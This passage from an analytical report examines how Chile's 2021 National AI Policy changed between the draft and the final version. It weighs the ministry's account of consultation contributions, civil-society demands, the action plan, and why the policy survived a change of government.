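The draft's objective was to "empower the country" and encourage debate about AI's ethical dilemmas. In the final policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia replaced this objective with the aim of putting Chile at the global forefront of AI, through research and innovation that would support sustainable development and "improve our quality of life".

The final policy substantially changed the draft's general objective, a sentence that 87.2% of respondents had supported. The ministry explained in the consultation report that it had merged a separate mission and vision into a single objective, after suggestions about the presentation. But the published draft already had a single general objective, and it had no mission or vision.

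The new wording partly answers one written complaint. Derechos Digitales had asked whether the policy was meant to improve people's lives, as the draft's first principle promised, or to empower the country, as its general objective said. Both now mention quality of life. But the group had also criticised the draft for "techno-optimism", and the final objective of joining the vanguard is hardly more cautious than the draft's objective of encouraging debate.

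The ministry's account of the principles is only partly right. Sustainable development does appear in the general objective, as the ministry wrote, but "AI for sustainable development" is also still the second of the four principles. The ministry split the contents of "safe AI" between two principles, although it wrote that it had moved them into "inclusive AI". Transparency and data quality went to the inclusive principle, while risk assessments and the protection of critical algorithms went to the first principle, on people's well-being.

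The final policy moved "AI in society" into the inclusive principle and kept most of its text. The ministry presented one of the surviving passages, on drawing on collective intelligence through open deliberation, as a contribution from the consultation, but it was already in the draft. Participants are more likely to have influenced the list of groups that AI should include. The draft mentioned gender, children and adolescents, and the final policy added sexual diversity, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and the most vulnerable parts of the economy.

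### Were the new objectives new?

The most convincing case of influence is the reordering of the policy's first axis. The draft axis began with infrastructure, followed by talent and data. According to the ministry, respondents questioned why buying equipment came before developing people's abilities. The ministry accepted the criticism and put talent first, reasoning that skilled people would allow Chile to supply AI solutions before consuming other countries' technology. The report records the objection, the decision and the reason, and the final policy matches that account. However, the new order did not commit anyone to spending more on training.

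Another objective that the Ministerio de Ciencia labelled as new was to give all Chilean workers the skills to use, develop and critically analyse AI. The draft had already included this training, in nearly identical wording, as an action under technical education. The final policy made it more prominent by turning it into an objective.

Five objectives in the final policy had no equivalent among the draft's objectives, but four of them came from actions already in the draft: training workers, planning infrastructure, measuring AI's productivity and making algorithms transparent. The fifth, on forecasting the country's need for AI specialists, is mostly new, and the ministry attributed it to the consultation.

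Promoting an action to an objective could still change its content. The draft's action on algorithmic transparency promised recommendations that the government could test in risky areas. In the final policy it became an objective, which also calls for timely and clear information about the algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions. The ministry did not include this objective in its report's list of changes.

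Some of the ministry's smaller claims are well supported. Respondents had complained that the section on connectivity explained the benefits of 5G at length but not how Chile would build it faster. The final policy moves the explanation to a footnote and promises faster tenders for fibre-optic cable in the far north and south. The ministry also wrote that, in the same section, the idea of a global connectivity hub had replaced one about open data. But the hub was already in the draft, and the objective on open data was in a different section.

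This error and the one about the mission and vision may both have arisen because staff compared the final policy with a working version that the public never saw. That would fit the informant's recollection, reported by Hernández and colleagues, that the text shown to experts differed from the one put out for consultation. Careless editing would explain the errors just as well.

### What the report left out

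The ministry removed or weakened several proposals without saying so.

| Subject | Draft | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Workers facing automation | Protect them and help resolve disputes, without harming productivity or the adoption of technology | "Provide support" |
| Ethics and rights | Develop a system of governance that respects fundamental rights | Build "regulatory certainties" that respect fundamental rights under the Constitution and the law |
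| Culture, arts and heritage | A separate objective with two actions | One action under intellectual property |
| Research with a gender perspective | A separate action for research centres | No equivalent action |

The change on workers is less drastic than it looks, because the final policy keeps the draft's two actions almost word for word. These were to encourage reflection on work with machines and to study labour law. The ministry removed the draft's promise of a way to resolve disputes, for which it had never proposed a mechanism, and the condition about productivity. In its report, the ministry mentioned neither removal and wrote that suggestions had led it to say more about AI's benefits and about creating jobs.

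The final policy drops a more concrete proposal from the ethics section. The draft had proposed grading uses of AI by how seriously they could affect fundamental rights, then setting requirements for risk assessment and continuous monitoring, though it had the weakness of relying on self-regulation for the grading. Only the section on gender still requires evaluation to match the importance of the application.

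Culture is the clearest omission from the report. About 83% of respondents supported the draft's objective on culture, but the ministry printed their ratings without comment and then removed the objective. The remaining action promotes AI research for the creative industries and keeps some language about critical reflection and better data, but the plan to use AI in heritage information systems is gone. The informants who complained that the ministry had neglected the roundtables' discussion of culture had a good argument, at least about the final text.

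On gender, the ministry wrote that it had combined the action on research with one on monitoring women's participation. The monitoring action in the final policy covers indicators and participation rates, but not how researchers should take gender into account.

A small edit to the section on intellectual property also concerns participation. In the draft, Chile would follow other countries in holding public consultations on changes to the rules. The final policy describes these consultations as "non-binding".

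### A worked example: personal data

Personal data protection shows how hard it is to judge what the consultation achieved. In its report, the ministry listed three strategies that it had added to the objective on data after receiving contributions. One was to update the personal data protection law, but the draft's ethics section had already included a strategy with exactly the same title.

The text beneath the title did change. In the draft, the ministry called Chile's outdated regulation a "pending debt" that the country had to remedy "with urgency", and described a reformed law as a priority. In the final version, it promised to promote "the pending legislative work" and to incorporate lessons from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law.

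The reference to Europe makes the direction of reform clearer, since the European law gives people enforceable rights over their data. Other edits weakened the strategy. They changed pilots of "impact assessment" to pilots of "technical evaluations" and replaced two references to encryption with more general language about security. The draft also supported research that would allow the use of data without endangering a fundamental right, but the final text refers to the policy's principles instead.

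The surrounding section partly makes up for this. Its introduction calls for a reformed law that protects privacy and prevents arbitrary discrimination. The draft said the state should "seek to protect" personal data when publishing its records, whereas the final policy says the state must protect that data and follow standards of informed consent.

The protection of personal data became more prominent and slightly better connected to international practice, but the commitment to reform was no stronger. Informants told Hernández and colleagues that the policy's treatment of the subject remained superficial. That seems fair, since the strategy does not propose a supervisory authority, penalties or a date for the new law. Both versions refer to bills that would amend the 1999 law, so neither the policy nor the consultation started the reform.

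Derechos Digitales may have influenced the strategy's move from the ethics axis to the enabling factors, since the group had asked the ministry to treat legal rules as an enabling factor. But other people could have asked for the same thing, and the ministry may simply have wanted to put everything about data in one place.

Of the other two data strategies, one promotes projects such as the Data Observatory, which the draft had already mentioned in its plans for scientific data. The other, which supports communities of people who use public-interest data, appears to be new.

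### What happened to the written demands?

Derechos Digitales put its main criticisms in writing, so they are easier to follow than the anonymous comments.

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Put human rights at the centre | Partly met: the first principle now includes them |
| Treat legal rules as an enabling factor | Met for personal data only |
| Make gender a guide for the whole policy | Mostly unmet: it remains a separate section |
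| Base the policy on a full diagnosis of AI in Chile | Unmet: the ministry promised to create indicators |
| Give each action a responsible body and a deadline | Partly met in the action plan |

The final policy strengthened the draft's language on human rights, but only to a limited extent. The draft's first principle covered well-being and avoiding harm, while the final one requires "unrestricted respect" for everyone's human rights. The group also wanted companies to be responsible for protecting those rights. The ministry weakened the requirement on suppliers in the consumer protection section. Under the draft, suppliers "must" try to use fair and explainable algorithms; under the final policy, the government would work with suppliers towards this. The final policy does add that authorities should be able to supervise consumer protection properly.

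One specific criticism may have changed the policy. The draft gave a system for identifying children at risk of dropping out of school as an example of successful AI in government. Derechos Digitales doubted that the system was AI, and pointed out that nobody had published an evaluation showing that it worked. The final policy omits the example, but it also omits the other government examples in the same passage, so the ministry may just have been shortening the text.

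On the demand for clear actions, the ministry promised in the final policy that an accompanying plan would name responsible bodies and deadlines. *Plan de Acción, Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, by Arancibia, Ávila and colleagues, lists a responsible party, a status and a starting year for each of the 35 initiatives on talent, but no end dates.

The status column lists ten initiatives as under way and two as complete. The other 23 were "recommendations", which Arancibia and colleagues define as actions that participants in the policy's preparation had proposed but the responsible services had not confirmed. These included reforming the school curriculum and creating an AI course for teachers. About two thirds of the plan for talent, the subject the ministry had moved to the front, therefore still consisted of proposals to other public bodies or to the ministry itself.

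The supposedly new objective on training workers had four initiatives. Three were already under way or complete: a Python programming course, courses in online commerce for small businesses, and work on adding AI to an existing digital-skills programme. The fourth was a recommendation to publicise private courses. These initiatives fall well short of teaching every worker to analyse AI critically.

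Piñera had asked for a plan in 2019, and the ministry wrote in the draft that it would add specific actions to the final version, so the plan's existence cannot be credited to the group.

### Can anyone follow a contribution into the text?

Hernández and colleagues had criticised the ministry for not publishing the roundtable discussions. The consultation report improved on this by going through the policy section by section and describing suggestions the ministry had accepted. But it did not link any suggestion to a person, an organisation or even a numbered response, and it usually did not say how many people had made each one.

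The ministry also did not explain rejections. It reported roughly what it had set out to report, the main criteria for accepting contributions, so a respondent whose proposal was missing could not learn whether the staff had rejected it, overlooked it or merged it with another. Under many objectives, the explanation is little more than a statement that contributions had improved the wording.

Even an accepted suggestion is hard to attribute. The ministry wrote that it had combined the consultation responses with discussions among experts and ministries. If a respondent, an expert and another ministry all asked for the same change, the report would credit the consultation.

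The ministry published disaggregated results on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, which makes the ratings easier to check. But readers cannot tell from the data why officials accepted or rejected a proposal. They also cannot tell which organisation made it, because the consultation was anonymous.

The ministry could still have made the anonymous responses traceable by numbering each one and publishing a table of every proposal, the decision on it and a short reason. Participants could then have found their own comments without revealing their names. With only 209 responses, even a small team could have managed this.

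### Approval and publication

On 24 June 2021, the interministerial committee for science policy agreed to recommend the AI policy to the president. The government approved it in September through Decree 20 and launched it on 27 or 28 October, depending on the source. The official gazette published the decree on 3 December.

The consultation report is dated October 2021, so participants received the ministry's explanation only after the government had approved the text, too late to use it to challenge a decision. A decree is easier to replace than a law because a new government can change it without asking Congress.

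### Did participation help the policy survive?

President Gabriel Boric, a left-wing opponent of Piñera, took office in March 2022. His government kept the AI policy and later updated it. Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre argue that broad participation helped the policy survive. UNESCO's assessment of Chile repeats the claim, but Guridi and Pertuzé also worked on that assessment, so it is not independent confirmation.

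The argument is plausible. People who had discussed the policy might have objected if the new government had abandoned it, and a government that valued participation would have found it easier to adopt a text developed through roundtables than one written only by Piñera's advisers. But there are several other explanations.

AI policy already had support across party lines. The Senate commission that called for a national strategy in 2019 had a centre-left chairman. Keeping the policy also required little spending, since it had little secured funding and many of its actions were only recommendations. In late 2022, the release of ChatGPT made AI much more prominent, so abandoning a national policy would have looked odd.

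It probably also helped that people involved in the policy took posts in the new government. Gainza, probably one of the critical informants, became undersecretary of science when the government changed, and Etcheverry, from the expert committee, became science minister in March 2023. Etcheverry's appointment could well explain the decision to reconvene the experts in 2023 and revise the policy, but not why the policy had already lasted a year by then.

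Gainza's role is harder to separate from participation. If following the process had given her an interest in improving the policy, her appointment would support a version of Guridi and colleagues' argument. Etcheverry's appointment would not support it, because she had taken part as an invited expert. The survival of one policy is not enough to test that argument. Comparing it with policies from the same government that involved fewer people, or asking the incoming officials why they kept it, would be more informative.

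The ministry continued to involve the public when it updated the policy in 2024. About 300 people took part in workshops, far fewer than at the earlier roundtables, but the online consultation drew more responses than the first one.
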